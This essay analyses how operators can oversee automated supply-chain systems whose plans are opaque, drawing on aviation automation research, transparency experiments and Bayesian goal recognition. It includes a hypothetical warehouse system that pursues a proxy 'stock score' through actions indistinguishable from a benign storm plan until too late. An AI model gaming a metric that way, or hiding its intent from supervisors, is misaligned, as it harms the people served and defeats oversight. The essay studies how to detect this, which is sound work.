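# Human oversight of automated infrastructure when operators cannot tell what the system is planning

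## Systems that decide before anyone asks

Automated infrastructure is the equipment and software that keeps goods, traffic, water or electricity moving and acts on its own measurements without waiting for an instruction. Warehouses, freight networks, pipelines and power grids all depend on it. People seldom steer such a system directly. They set its targets and limits, and an operator supervises it while it runs and is responsible for intervening when it goes wrong.

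Many systems that act without being asked are easy to oversee. A pump that starts when a tank runs low, for example, does one foreseeable thing. Oversight gets harder when software commits money, vehicles or stock. A preemptive decision is an approval, routing or stock decision that a system makes on its own initiative and puts into effect before a person has reviewed it. Supply chains already have examples of all three types.

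Approving changes to orders is the most clerical case. Suppliers constantly ask buyers to accept a later date or a different price on orders already placed. SourceDay (2026), which sells software that handles such requests for manufacturers and distributors, reported that its system found 597,000 of them eligible for automatic resolution and carried out 52,000, about 9%, without manual intervention. The company counts all 597,000 as AI-governed decisions in its headline, but only the 52,000 meet the definition above. Buyers set the tolerances, and the common recommendations were mild, such as accepting a delay of less than seven days or a small price rise within a set limit.

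Routing a load can mean deciding whether to send a truck at all. In less-than-truckload shipping, one truck collects freight from up to 20 shippers, and when it misses a pickup, someone has to find out why and decide what to do next. The freight broker C.H. Robinson (2026) gave this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that turn a goal into steps and carry them out with software tools. One agent phones the carrier and another decides what to do. The company reports that the two agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once, which is far too many for one person to check first. It also reports that wasted return trips have fallen by 42%.

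Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects surplus goods and automatically reroutes them to the stores that need them most. The retailer credits it with savings of more than $55 million. In a disruption such as a sudden fire, by contrast, the systems generate possible actions and employees carry them out, Walmart's head of supply chain technology told CIO Dive (2026).

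### How much companies have handed over

All of these figures come from firms describing their own products or operations. Survey results are more modest, although consultancies with services to sell ran most of the surveys. HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over*, a 2026 study with the services firm Genpact, screened 242 senior supply chain leaders. It counted 83% of organisations as investing in AI, including 22% still at the planning stage, and only 13% had completed deployment in even one area. The researchers then met more than 30 other leaders in New York and London and asked about operations that run from detection to action with no person involved. Hardly anyone could point to one in their own company. The exceptions were narrow tasks, such as choosing a carrier or matching an invoice to its order and delivery. One leader who had claimed an autonomous function beforehand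 conceded that the system only flagged issues and people did the rest.

Other surveys give similar figures. In a survey behind AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across purchasing. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 140 supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI. Its analyst added that even among the successful, few had embedded AI in core operations. In Capgemini's survey of 1,000 executives, summarised in MH&L's *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*, the share that had piloted or implemented agents was 22%, up from 16% a year before. Over the same year, the share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%.

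*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reported that 79% of 2,005 executives across 17 industries had agents in production, which looks out of line with the other figures. Part of the gap is scope, since the survey covered whole companies, including banks and hospitals. The rest probably comes from the word "production", which doesn't specify who approves an agent's actions, so an agent can be in daily use without making preemptive decisions. An earlier survey of 545 executives, described in Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research*, found that nearly 80% of organisations kept people as final approvers of most agent actions.

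Some claims about autonomous supply chains go well beyond current practice. In *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, Gieger and Metzger (2026) write that agents can now detect a disruption, choose a response and execute it in minutes rather than days. Metzger heads industry AI at the software vendor SAP, and the two acknowledge that most supply chains still need people to interpret the outputs and act on them. Gartner (2026) expects 60% of supply chain disruptions to be resolved without human intervention by 2031, but advises companies in the meantime to fully automate only low-risk decisions. Current practice roughly matches that advice. Another SAP executive told TechTarget that many lower-impact decisions can already run "lights out", without human involvement, but that customers want a person to approve anything that affects several companies at once.

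There is a reasonable case for giving systems more autonomy, because waiting for approval can cost more than a mistake. HFS Research gives the example of a shipment that needs rerouting. A wrong automatic choice might add $50 per kilo in air freight, but waiting seven hours for someone to log in and approve the change may cost more. HFS Research would still keep a person involved in decisions with clinical consequences, and it quotes a Mount Sinai executive as saying that running out of stock in a hospital supply chain is a clinical event.

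Surveys about AI agents also miss much of the automation that is not an agent, including systems that already make preemptive decisions on a large scale. Alibaba's restocking system, for example, is a trained neural network that does not use a language model in a loop to turn goals into steps. According to *DeepStock* (2026), the developers' own account, by October 2025 the system managed replenishment for every product that Alibaba sells on its consumer platform.

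### One night at a distributor

In a hypothetical case, the system that runs a hospital-supply distributor approves an order for 4,000 units of a product at 02:00, moves 1,500 units from one warehouse to another and reroutes six trucks, all without being asked. The operator can see all three actions on a screen and confirm that each is within the system's permissions.

The operator cannot see why the system is taking these actions. It may be placing stock where roads will stay open during a coming storm, or ordering enough to qualify for a supplier's volume discount. Or it may be raising its stock score, an internal measure of how many products are above their target level in each warehouse, without getting more supplies to any hospital.

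The plan is the further actions the system is set to take, including what it would do if circumstances changed. If the system acted that night because of the storm, its plan might include sending the trucks back if the forecast improves. If it acted because of the discount, a better forecast would change nothing, and it may place another large order before the offer expires. The intent is the goal the plan serves, as far as one can ascribe a goal to the system. Neither word implies consciousness. A thermostat has a plan in this limited sense, because it is set to switch the heating off at 20 degrees.

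Opacity of intent means that operators can see a system's actions but not the plan or goal behind them. It can occur even when nobody is hiding anything and the operator has an exact list of what the system did. Its severity depends heavily on how the system works, because different kinds of software store their plans in different places, and some store none that a person could look up.

### Where the plan sits

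When a system follows fixed rules, operators can read its plan in the code. Under the classic stock rule, the base-stock policy, each product has a target level *S*. The system adds up the units on the shelf and on the way, and orders the difference whenever the total is below *S*. If *S* is 10,000 and the total is 6,000, it orders 4,000. An operator who finds this rule behind the 02:00 order can immediately rule out the storm as a direct cause, because the formula doesn't include weather (although a person may have raised *S* last week with the weather in mind). The operator can also predict what the rule will do tomorrow at any stock level. Large collections of rules do interact in ways that their writers missed, but somebody can trace the interaction afterwards by reading the code.

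An optimisation solver works from a mathematical statement of the problem. Its designers define a cost, such as the sum of purchase prices, freight and a penalty for each unit short, and a list of constraints, such as warehouse space and driver hours. The solver then searches for the lowest-cost set of orders and movements that meets every constraint. The resulting plan is a complete schedule, but it may be too large to read. A distributor with 20,000 products in five warehouses and a 28-day schedule has 2.8 million stock levels. The operator can find the 1,500-unit transfer in the schedule and see what the solver has planned for Thursday, but not why. If the solver runs again every night on new forecasts, Thursday's entry may be gone by Wednesday. To learn how the schedule would respond to a storm, someone has to change the inputs and run the solver again.

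A learned controller may have no explicit plan. Such controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A neural network generates orders, a simulator calculates their consequences and returns a reward, typically a form of profit, and training adjusts the network until the reward stops improving. The trained network takes in tonight's stock, prices and forecasts and outputs only tonight's order, so there are no planned orders for later nights to look up.

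Operators can test how a controller's decisions would change under different conditions. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) picked three products at random, held the date fixed, fed its controller a range of stock levels and recorded the purchase it made at each. A person can compare the resulting curve with the base-stock rule, under which every additional unit in stock cuts the order by one until the order reaches zero. This method is useful, but it varies only one input at a time. A controller that reads hundreds of inputs has far more combinations than anyone can try, so the combination that occurs during a storm may not have been tested.

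*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes standard methods as very sensitive to their settings and prone to inventory orders that are hard to interpret. Alibaba responded by building inventory theory into the network's output to steer training towards sensible stocking behaviour. This constraint also made training easier. With the base-stock version, one algorithm needed 11 trial configurations instead of 17 to beat a rival method, and another needed 7 instead of 32. The constraint helps operators by narrowing what the controller can do, but it does not provide a written record of the controller's plan.

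Operators also cannot predict which way a controller will move from its training goal alone. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes live trials at a large e-retailer in which learned policies, trained for profit, replaced a base-stock rule for thousands of products over several months. One policy cut inventory by 15.2%. A different learned policy, tested in two further trials, raised inventory by 11.1% and 3.3%, and increased reward by 3.5% and 2.7% respectively.

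An AI agent keeps part of its plan in text. Given a goal in ordinary language, it writes out steps, calls software tools, reads the results and revises the steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. Conventional automation applies an existing mapping from situations to actions, whereas an agent puts together a course of action after someone states a goal. Foster grants that learning systems blur the distinction, since the language model inside an agent is a fixed function while it runs. The practical difference for the operator is still large, because an agent working overnight for the distributor might leave a note reading "storm expected Thursday, moving stock inland", which is more than any solver or neural network controller offers.

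That note covers only part of the plan. The rest depends on what the tools return and how the model will respond, which no one has written down. Repeating the same task may also produce a different plan. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that language-model agents running a simulated supply chain could make inconsistent decisions when given the same prompt again, and that agents that were efficient on average occasionally placed orders that drove up the cost of the whole chain. Further training on synthetic supply chain data made them much more reliable. Many working systems combine these designs, for instance an agent that calls a solver and then applies fixed rules to the answer, so their plans are split among the different components.

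### Where the person stands

Whatever the design, a person can stand to a given decision in one of four ways:

- consenting first: the decision takes effect only once the person has approved it;
- able to veto: the system announces the decision and carries it out unless the person stops it in time;
- told afterwards: the person learns of the decision when it has already taken effect;
- not told: the decision takes effect and no notice of it reaches the person.

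A single system can use several of these arrangements. SourceDay's software acts at once on a small date change and pauses for a buyer when the risk is higher. The operator's role therefore depends on the decision, and a company that says it keeps "a human in the loop" has not said which decisions wait for that human. A decision that waits for consent is not preemptive, but one that is open to veto becomes preemptive if nobody reviews it before the time runs out, which is likely at 02:00.

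The worry that people may be unable to keep up with the machines they supervise is much older than any of these products. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it in *Science* in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His evidence, slight by present standards, was that checkers programs could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He drew two separate difficulties from this. Operators of such programs no longer understand the machine's "real tactical intentions", and the machine may act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before it has finished.

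Wiener distinguished between being able to intervene and knowing when to do so. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because he receives no signals about his body's position. An operator with a working off switch can have a similar problem: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

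His industrial example does not depend on a fast machine. The owner of a bottle factory has it programmed for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the story prevents him from halting the line during those months, but he does not know that he needs to.

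## What a supervisor must be able to predict

To know that he should halt the line, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had to foresee the unsold stock while it was still small. The operator at the hospital-supply distributor has the same problem at 02:00, and a short argument explains why:

1. To prevent harm, an operator has to recognise that an action is bad before it takes effect, or at least before the damage becomes permanent.
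2. Whether an action is bad often depends on the steps that follow it.
3. An operator who cannot see the system's plan does not know those steps.
4. The operator will therefore often intervene too late, or have to guess.

The transfer of 1,500 units between warehouses is sensible if the system will send the stock back once the storm has passed. But if the system will next cancel the delivery that was due to refill the first warehouse, nearby hospitals may run short by the weekend. The operator sees the same screen in both cases. By the time the cancellation appears, the trucks have left and the supplier may have sold the goods to someone else.

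The argument doesn't cover every bad action. Ordering a product that the manufacturer has recalled is bad whatever comes next, and a simple check can catch it. The difficult cases are actions that are acceptable on their own but harmful as part of a particular plan.

Suppose the system makes a transfer like this on 100 nights. On 95 of them the plan is harmless, and stopping the transfer would waste $10,000. On the other 5, letting it through would lose $100,000. An operator who cannot tell the plans apart has to treat all 100 nights alike. Stopping every transfer would waste $950,000 and allowing every transfer would lose $500,000, so the cheaper policy is to allow them all, including the five harmful ones. An operator who could see the plans would stop only those five and lose nothing.

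If *p* is the probability that a plan is harmless, *C* is the loss from stopping a harmless plan, and *L* is the loss from allowing a harmful one, then allowing the plan has a lower expected loss than stopping it whenever (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *p* × *C*. An operator who never intervenes may therefore be deciding sensibly given the information on the screen.

### When supervisors can manage without the plan

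One objection is that people routinely supervise experts without knowing their plans. A hospital's chief executive cannot predict what a surgeon will do next in an operation, but nobody considers the surgeon out of control.

However, the executive knows a good deal about what the surgeon will *not* do. The surgeon has trained for years under professional norms, could lose their licence, and will call a colleague when a case is unusual. The third premise is therefore slightly too strong. A supervisor doesn't need to know every step in advance, only enough to rule out the harmful ones. Without that knowledge, supervising experts goes badly too. The London bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after its managers let a trader in Singapore build up positions that they did not understand.

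Some software easily meets this weaker requirement. The base-stock rule orders only enough to bring stock up to its target, so its operator can rule out a huge order as long as the target and stock count are right. The operator of a learned controller cannot rule one out unless someone has built in a limit. An AI agent learned from text written by people who share ordinary business norms, so it may follow those norms most of the time. The company has to test this for itself, because it cannot rely on a licence or on the agent's fear of dismissal.

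The other objection is that a good track record may be enough, since most people take lifts without knowing how the controller schedules them. A track record does count as evidence. By a standard estimate, if a system has run for *n* nights without a serious failure, and the nights are alike and independent, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean nights, nearly three years, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% a night, or roughly one failure a year. That may be acceptable for boxes of gloves but not for blood products.

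The formula also depends on tomorrow night being like the nights in the record. If none of the 1,000 nights included a major storm, the record is weak evidence of how the system will behave in one. The record loses much of its value when the vendor retrains the network or replaces the language model, because an earlier version produced it.

Relying on a system's track record works best when conditions are stable and mistakes are cheap to undo. If five of 100 transfers are bad and each costs $2,000 to reverse instead of $100,000, letting all 100 through loses only $10,000. There is then little reason to spend money on revealing the system's plans, as long as someone notices the mistakes while they can still be reversed.

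### Three questions from the cockpit

Aviation ran into this problem early, because airliners acquired computers that could fly most of a journey. Earl Wiener, an aviation researcher, reported in the 1980s that pilots of these aircraft kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? A complete list of the system's actions answers only the first question. The pilot also needs to know the system's intent to understand why it is acting, and its plan to predict what it will do next.

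Pilots struggled with these questions partly because an autopilot has modes, which are settings that change how it behaves and interprets instructions. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how operators keep track of complex systems, lists in slides on automation a 1992 crash near Strasbourg as a possible mode error. The crew of an Airbus A320 may have commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of one at 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of about 140 knots, a 3.3-degree slope means losing roughly 800 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending about four times as fast as its crew intended.

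An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its operator did not expect. Mode confusion is a common cause, since an autopilot can change modes without a new command, for example when the aircraft nears its target altitude. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots' use of flight management computers in the early 1990s. They traced most of the pilots' difficulties to poor awareness of the current mode and gaps in their understanding of how the automation worked. These gaps could stay hidden on routine flights and appear when something unusual happened and time was short.

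Warehouse software could easily confuse its operators in the same way. For example, it might switch to a storm setting when the forecast passes some threshold, and then treat the number an operator enters as a minimum order instead of a maximum. An operator who entered 500 to cap the order would then make the software order at least 500.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. When a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, the autopilot lowered the left wing to compensate, and the crew did not see how serious the problem had become. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled to the right, fell steeply and was extensively damaged. A distributor's system might similarly compensate for a failing supplier by moving stock between warehouses. Each transfer would look routine until the stock ran out.

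Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. These correspond roughly to Earl Wiener's three questions. An operator who cannot tell what the system is planning can still perceive what is happening, but is less able to understand it or project what will happen next. An operator with excellent data on every truck can therefore still have poor situation awareness.

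### What happens to people who only watch

Poor displays explain part of the difficulty, but automation also changes the operator's job. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied process control, describes the consequences. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person spends most of the time monitoring, which people do badly for long periods, and gets little practice at running the process. When the automation fails, the situation is usually abnormal, and the operator needs more skill than before.

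Bainbridge also noticed that working operators know a lot about the current state of a plant. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm after hours of passive watching doesn't get this preparation.

Human factors researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris tested it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants did a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that awareness was most likely lower because participants had shifted from actively processing information to passively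 receiving it. How much control participants kept made a large difference, which suggested that an intermediate level of automation might be best.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested that suggestion more widely in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by their results, counting only statistically significant differences, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A value of +1 means that the measured result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

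| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The meta-analysis found that more automation improved routine work but worsened recovery from breakdowns, and that no intermediate degree of automation avoided this trade-off. The harm was clearest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as it does in every preemptive decision. Across the six experiments that compared the two, the degree of automation had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown.

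That figure is striking but fragile, because the individual results show a breakdown test in only two of the six experiments and the researchers chose the boundary after seeing the data. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, showed no relation in four and rose in two. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) was one exception. In it, 30 people worked on a simulated control task through several automation failures, and more automation went with better situation awareness (a tau of +0.60) and, oddly, higher perceived workload (+0.80).

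Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis in a reply to another researcher, doubt that anyone can deduce from such data how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. This is a serious reason not to apply the numbers to a distributor. The direction of the effect on recovery still seems credible to me as a default, since the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of the task.

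Operators also need time to regain control, which makes the problem worse. Schwarz, in a paper on automated driving, cites evidence that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to stabilise it completely. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers more than 400 metres in those 15 seconds. A supply chain moves more slowly, but its operator has far more to catch up on than a driver does.

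People also tend to favour automated suggestions and discount contrary evidence, even when that evidence is right. This automation bias can lead an operator to act on bad advice or miss a problem that the machine failed to flag. In one simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Complacency, a related habit, means checking too little because the system is usually right. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, far fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked without it.

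Experience does not reliably eliminate complacency, but complacency drops sharply when a system's reliability varies, presumably because people keep checking a machine that sometimes fails. This complicates the defence based on track record, because a long run of good decisions is evidence that the next one will be good but also makes the operator less likely to catch a bad one.

### Showing the operator what comes next

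If operators intervene badly because they cannot see the plan, showing it to them should help. Researchers have tested this mostly with military simulations in which software recommends how to use unmanned vehicles. Many of the displays follow a scheme that Jessie Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes the scheme and several of the experiments. The most basic display shows the system's current state, goals and plan. A fuller display adds the system's reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the fullest adds predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

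In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants completed eight missions with each of three displays, which revealed different amounts of information. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Its preference was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Participants made better choices as the display revealed more, and they were best at telling good recommendations from bad ones with the fullest display. Their workload and response time did not increase.

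This evidence is encouraging, but the test favored the displays. The software erred because it lacked information that participants could get elsewhere, so someone who knew what the commander wanted could check the reasoning on the screen against that knowledge. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified display, participants again made the best decisions with the fullest version, but they took longer to respond. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants spent the extra time reading. A veto window, the time between when a decision is announced and when it takes effect, has to be long enough for that reading.

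Predictions seem particularly useful to display. In another simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, people worked alongside a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Displaying the robot's predictions along with its reasons helped people anticipate what it would do and understand why it was doing it. The improvement in understanding was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload did not change.

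More detail can also make a supervisor's performance worse. In an experiment with RoboLeader, a program that suggested route changes for a convoy, participants saw either a bare recommendation, a recommendation with a reason ("dense fog ahead"), or the same reason with the age of the information. Adding the reason made participants less complacent and improved their choices. When the display also gave the information's age, which was hard to interpret, performance fell to roughly the level seen with the bare recommendation, even though participants reported more trust in the software. In a follow-up where participants had information about both routes, the added reasoning did not help anyone much and hurt the performance of those most prone to complacency.

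For oversight, the kind of error a display prevents matters more than the operator's overall accuracy. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. An operator who accepts 60 of the good ones and rejects 15 of the bad ones makes 75 correct decisions. If a new display leads the operator to accept 72 good ones but reject only 13 bad ones, the total rises to 85, but the number of bad recommendations accepted also rises, from 10 to 12.

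Experiments have found that detailed displays can help or hurt people's ability to judge automated advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each reviewed 200 recommendations from software that was right 75% of the time, half of them with a sparse display and half with a detailed one. With the detailed display, students made faster and more accurate decisions and felt their workload was lower. But two earlier experiments that the paper describes, by Tatasciore and colleagues, found that detailed displays also made people more inclined to agree, and that the gains came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants with detailed displays rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad.

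The 2024 experiment also tested a simpler remedy, in which the software reported whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Overall this made no difference. When the software reported lower confidence, participants rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

A systematic review of 17 experiments, part of Koen van de Merwe's dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency generally helped, though results varied considerably between tasks. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The dissertation reports the same pattern for systems that steer ships away from collisions. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes an experiment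 from the same programme with 34 nautical navigators, who are much closer to working operators than the students in most other tests.

According to *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency* (2023), increasing the number of agents that people work with may overload them and so reduce performance. A display that works when operators get one recommendation at a time may not work when they get hundreds.

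Applying these results to preemptive decisions takes some caution. In the experiments with recommendations, the software waited for an answer, and the researchers could display a plan or a reason. The distributor's trucks may have already left by the time the operator looks. If a neural network controller chose their routes, there may also be no stored plan to display, so someone would have to generate a prediction separately and check it.

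### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Even with a good display, a supervisor must be able to judge what it shows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents erodes this ability. Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi at the research institute Data & Society. They extend Bainbridge's irony to software that produces reasoning, tool calls and revised plans faster than a person can read them.

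Human supervision of an agent can decline gradually. A user who gives an agent a task and also supervises it wants the work finished but is supposed to slow it down. Repeated requests for permission cause approval fatigue, and the user starts looking for shortcuts. For instance, experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Meanwhile, the user practises the underlying work less, and someone new to the job may never learn it well enough to recognise a bad plan.

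Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that Bainbridge's industrial controllers did not pose. Developers often use people's approval to train language models. If a tired operator approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, further training may favour plans that operators check even less carefully. This feedback loop is plausible, but it would not affect the distributor's fixed stock rule or an agent whose developer never trains on its customers' decisions.

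This position paper argues for a view and proposes remedies, but reports no new experiment. The older research it builds on is reasonably strong. Researchers have studied the out-of-the-loop problem for decades, although their experiments disagree about situation awareness. The evidence specific to modern AI is thinner. It includes accounts by developers who find the work stultifying, research on people who rely too heavily on AI answers, and initial measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is very different from supervising a supply chain, and bored developers may still catch serious errors.

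Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. I find the difference in workload convincing, but operators may still be able to learn better habits, particularly if their employer gives them time to practise the work themselves. Better displays would not fully solve the problem, because people can skim an explanation as easily as a plan.

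The argument lacks evidence over time. To show that supervision itself causes the decline, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months and compare them with colleagues who still did the work by hand. They could measure the decline with one of the paper's proposed safeguards, in which a company plants known errors in an agent's output and counts how many its operators catch. If the distributor's staff caught 18 of 20 planted errors in January and 11 of 20 equally difficult ones in December, while colleagues who kept placing orders by hand stayed at 18, Mitchell and colleagues would have much stronger support for their claim.

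## Why a system's actions do not settle what it is planning

Different plans can begin with the same actions, and practice cannot remove this difficulty, even for an operator who catches every planted error. At 02:00 the distributor's operator has to infer what the system is set to do next from what it has already done. Computer scientists study a similar task called goal recognition, which *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines as inferring an agent's goal from a partial sequence of its actions. (An agent here is anything that acts, including a person or a warehouse system.) The observer starts with a model of the possible actions, the initial situation and a finite list of candidate goals. For the distributor's system, the three candidate goals are preparing for the storm, earning the supplier's discount and raising the stock score.

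### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after the operator sees an action. Each goal has a prior, which is its probability before the operator sees the action, and a likelihood, which is how probable the action would be if the system had that goal. The operator multiplies the two for each goal and divides each product by the sum of all the products. The results, called posteriors, add up to 1.

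Suppose the operator starts the night with priors of 0.90 for the storm, 0.09 for the discount and 0.01 for the stock score. The system then orders 4,000 units, transfers 1,500 and reroutes six trucks. If these actions are equally likely under all three goals, the likelihoods cancel out and the probabilities don't change. Even a complete record of the actions therefore doesn't help the operator tell which goal the system is pursuing.

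Next, the system cancels an inbound delivery. This makes little sense before a storm, but it could raise the stock score by freeing space and budget for other products that are just below their targets.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of cancelling | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the storm | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.71 |
| Earning the discount | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.14 |
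| Raising the stock score | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.14 |

The storm is still by far the most likely explanation, but the operator should now intervene. As before, stopping a harmless plan costs $10,000 and allowing a harmful one costs $100,000, so stopping has the lower expected cost once the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If only the score-raising plan is harmful, the cancellation has raised that probability from 1% to 14%. This comparison assumes that stopping still prevents the loss, which may not be true if the trucks have left.

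The answer depends heavily on the priors. An operator who had started with a probability of 0.001 for the stock score, and correspondingly more for the storm, would end at under 2% and let the plan continue. An operator who had started at 0.05 would end at 46%. Operators rarely find out which goal a past decision served, so it is hard to know which starting point is right.

*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) derives the likelihoods from how efficiently the observed actions use resources towards each goal, for example through a Boltzmann distribution, which makes costlier choices exponentially less likely. If the system can only keep or cancel the delivery, the probability that it cancels is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*βd*)), where *d* is the extra cost of cancelling, judged by the goal in question, and *β* measures how reliably the system picks the cheaper option. With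 costs in thousands of dollars and *β* set to 1, the probability is about 0.05 if cancelling costs $2,900 more than keeping the delivery and about 0.90 if cancelling saves $2,200.

If the operator gave cancelling a likelihood of zero under the storm goal, one accidental cancellation would rule out that goal, whatever the system did afterwards. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) avoids this by giving imperfectly explained sequences of actions a likelihood above zero, which allows for noise and for actions unrelated to the goal.

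The calculation covers only the listed goals. If a wrong stock count caused the cancellation, the three posteriors would still add up to 1. A low likelihood under every listed goal may mean that something is missing, but this can't be seen from the posteriors alone.

### When the plans diverge too late

Evidence that separates the plans is useful only if it arrives in time. Goal recognition design, the study of how to arrange a setting so that goals become apparent early, includes a measure of how late this evidence can arrive. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for at least two different goals. The length of the longest such sequence, called worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take while its goal is still ambiguous.

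In one example, an airport has domestic flights on one side and international flights on the other. Passengers can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn towards their gate, so anyone watching may learn nothing about their destination until the fifth step. The worst-case distinctiveness, which is the most steps a passenger can take without revealing their destination, is therefore 4.

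We can set out the distributor's night in the same way. Leaving the discount aside, suppose each of the other two goals has exactly one efficient plan, and each plan has six steps.

| Step | Preparing for the storm | Raising the stock score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 4,000 units | Order 4,000 units |
| 2 | Assign 1,500 units to another warehouse | Assign 1,500 units to another warehouse |
| 3 | Send out six trucks on new routes | Send out six trucks on new routes |
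| 4 | Update the stock records | Update the stock records |
| 5 | Keep the inbound delivery | Cancel the inbound delivery |
| 6 | Bring the 1,500 units back | Leave the 1,500 units where they are |

The plans share their first four steps, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4 and the goal becomes clear at step 5. The point of no return, after which nobody can undo the sequence without unacceptable losses, is step 3, when the trucks leave. The operator can therefore identify the goal only two steps too late. A clearer screen or a more alert operator would not help, because the plans' actions are identical until step 5.

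More generally, if the worst-case distinctiveness is *w* and the point of no return is step *r*, watching the system is certain to reveal its goal in time only if *w* + 1 < *r*. A system with several efficient plans for its goal may reveal that goal sooner than the worst case. In the example, each goal has only one efficient plan, so the delay is certain.

Engineers can calculate *w* before a system starts work. One method by Keren and colleagues models two agents that start together but pursue different goals. Each step they take together counts as slightly less than a full step, and a standard planning program finds the pair of plans with the lowest total. This reduction keeps the agents together as long as possible but is too small to justify a detour, so the number of shared steps is *w*. In the airport, any reduction below one-sixth of a step is small enough. With three candidate goals,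 engineers would need three such comparisons, one for each pair.

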